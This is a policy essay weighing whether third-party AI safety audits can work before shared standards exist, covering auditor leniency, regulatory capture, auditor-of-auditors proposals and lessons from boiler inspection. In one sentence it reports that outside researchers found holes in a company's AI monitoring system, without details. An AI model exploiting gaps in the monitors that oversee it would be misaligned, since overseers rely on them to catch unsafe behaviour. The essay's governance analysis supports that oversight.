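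Inspectors did teach legislators what to require, which supports the premise. But Massachusetts adopted its boiler rules about 40 years after Hartford's first inspections, and only after a disaster. Its legislators also had an easier decision than legislators do today, because they could see from hundreds of boiler explosions a year what tended to fail.

Legislators may learn less from AI auditors if companies heavily redact the auditors' reports, as Anthropic did with METR's. Legislators also seem to learn mainly what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies study that covers the period to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

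### The case against

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Assurance is only as good as the criteria behind it.
2. Companies that set the criteria set them where they can pass.
3. Competing auditors become lenient.
4. A clean report lowers the guard of the public and the legislature.

Governments that rely on audits without standards will therefore get false comfort, and may put off the rules that would protect people.

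Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst with a doctorate from the research organisation RAND, makes the sharpest case for the third premise. He criticises Fathom's plan, in which the government sets the outcomes, so he thinks auditors would become lenient even if standards existed. According to Broadband Breakfast, a September 2026 paper from Miranda Bogen's Center for Democracy & Technology warns of capture, in which an industry gains control of those who are supposed to check it.

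Weak criteria make a clean audit report less reassuring, but they have less effect on an audit's ability to warn people of serious problems, because an auditor can often recognise these without a standard. When METR and Redwood Research found holes in OpenAI's monitoring system, people could see that the holes needed fixing without first deciding how safe an AI company should be.

There is good evidence that companies prefer criteria they can meet, and some standards let them choose their own. Hadfield and Clark note that under ISO/IEC 42001 a business sets its own objectives for AI, such as fairness, and then works to meet them. An undemanding company would have little trouble meeting objectives it set itself. Industry-wide criteria would at least be the same for every company. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes on Google's behalf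 that an organisation backed by the industry and overseen by the federal government set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. The large developers would probably still have considerable influence over the organisation's standards.

Companies that write audit criteria might not always want them to be lax. The Center for Democracy & Technology also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. If a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million, that is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 5% for a start-up with $20 million. The large developer could therefore favour strict audits and gain from them. The centre adds that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Companies may therefore write criteria that are strict on some subjects and omit others.

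### Whether competition makes auditors lenient

Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost, because anything else would be bad business. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but they want this competition and rely on the government to maintain quality by withdrawing licences. The dispute is about whether the government would notice a lenient regulator and be willing to punish it.

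Lenient oversight is easiest to notice where accidents are common. If self-driving cars overseen by one private regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, the government can count the crashes. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a lenient verifier has two clients, each with a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that neither causes one in ten years is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the government would most likely see nothing wrong for a decade. It would have to judge the verifier's methods instead, as Hadfield and Clark's expert group would, and to do that it needs some idea of what a good method is.

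Punishing a lenient verifier is also hard in a small market. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail if there were only two or three AI companies. With six large developers and two clients per verifier, there would be three verifiers. Each would lose half its income if one client left, and withdrawing one licence would remove a third of the country's verifiers. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

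Hadfield and Clark reply that overseeing five or ten private regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies, and that rivals have reason to expose one another's cheating. They also cite the rating agencies and Boeing as warnings of what happens when governments fail to invest in oversight. They admit that their model can't supply political will.

Random assignment, which worked in Gujarat, would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive verifiers to invent better tests. This is a drawback for Fathom's plan, but a government could still reward accuracy, for instance by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings others could reproduce. Fathom itself says that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. Competition makes auditors lenient mainly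 when companies choose their own auditors and nobody repeats the work, and a government could change both without a technical standard.

### Whether clean reports lower the guard

Hadfield and Freedman themselves warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. The White House has shown some sign of this. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the policing to them. But Trump disliked regulation before the companies promised audits, so the promise may have given him an argument without changing his mind.

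The public doesn't seem to have relaxed. About three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require tests of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Hadfield and Freedman cite a national survey in which nearly 70% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. The Californian survey came before the White House pledge, and neither survey shows how people would react to a series of good audits. Outside reports on AI companies in 2026 mostly contained bad news, so they hardly test whether good audits would make people relax. The boiler laws fit that premise only loosely. Legislators waited through decades of private inspection before passing them, but most of those legislators had probably never relied on an inspector's report.

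### Writing the standards along the way

Brundage and colleagues accept parts of both arguments. They want audits to start at once, but they don't want auditors to assess companies only against their own policies. They list high-quality auditing standards first among the urgent challenges, because without them audits could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind changes in the industry.

To prevent this, they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees American accounting firms. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The standards would change as people learned from incidents. This is close to what happened with boilers, except that someone would be responsible for writing the rules from the start instead of after a disaster.

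However, these standards would mainly apply to auditors. Auditors would still judge the AI systems themselves largely by industry practice, which can leave out a serious danger, as the cantaloupe audit showed.

The order in which governments act also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's federal blueprint for listing obligations that have to be met in sequence without stating their prerequisites. The criticism covers audits and a rule that would tie government purchases to safety requirements. If an agency may buy only from developers that have passed an audit, but each passed against different criteria, the agency can't tell which of them is safer. Someone therefore has to write shared criteria before the purchasing rule can do much good.
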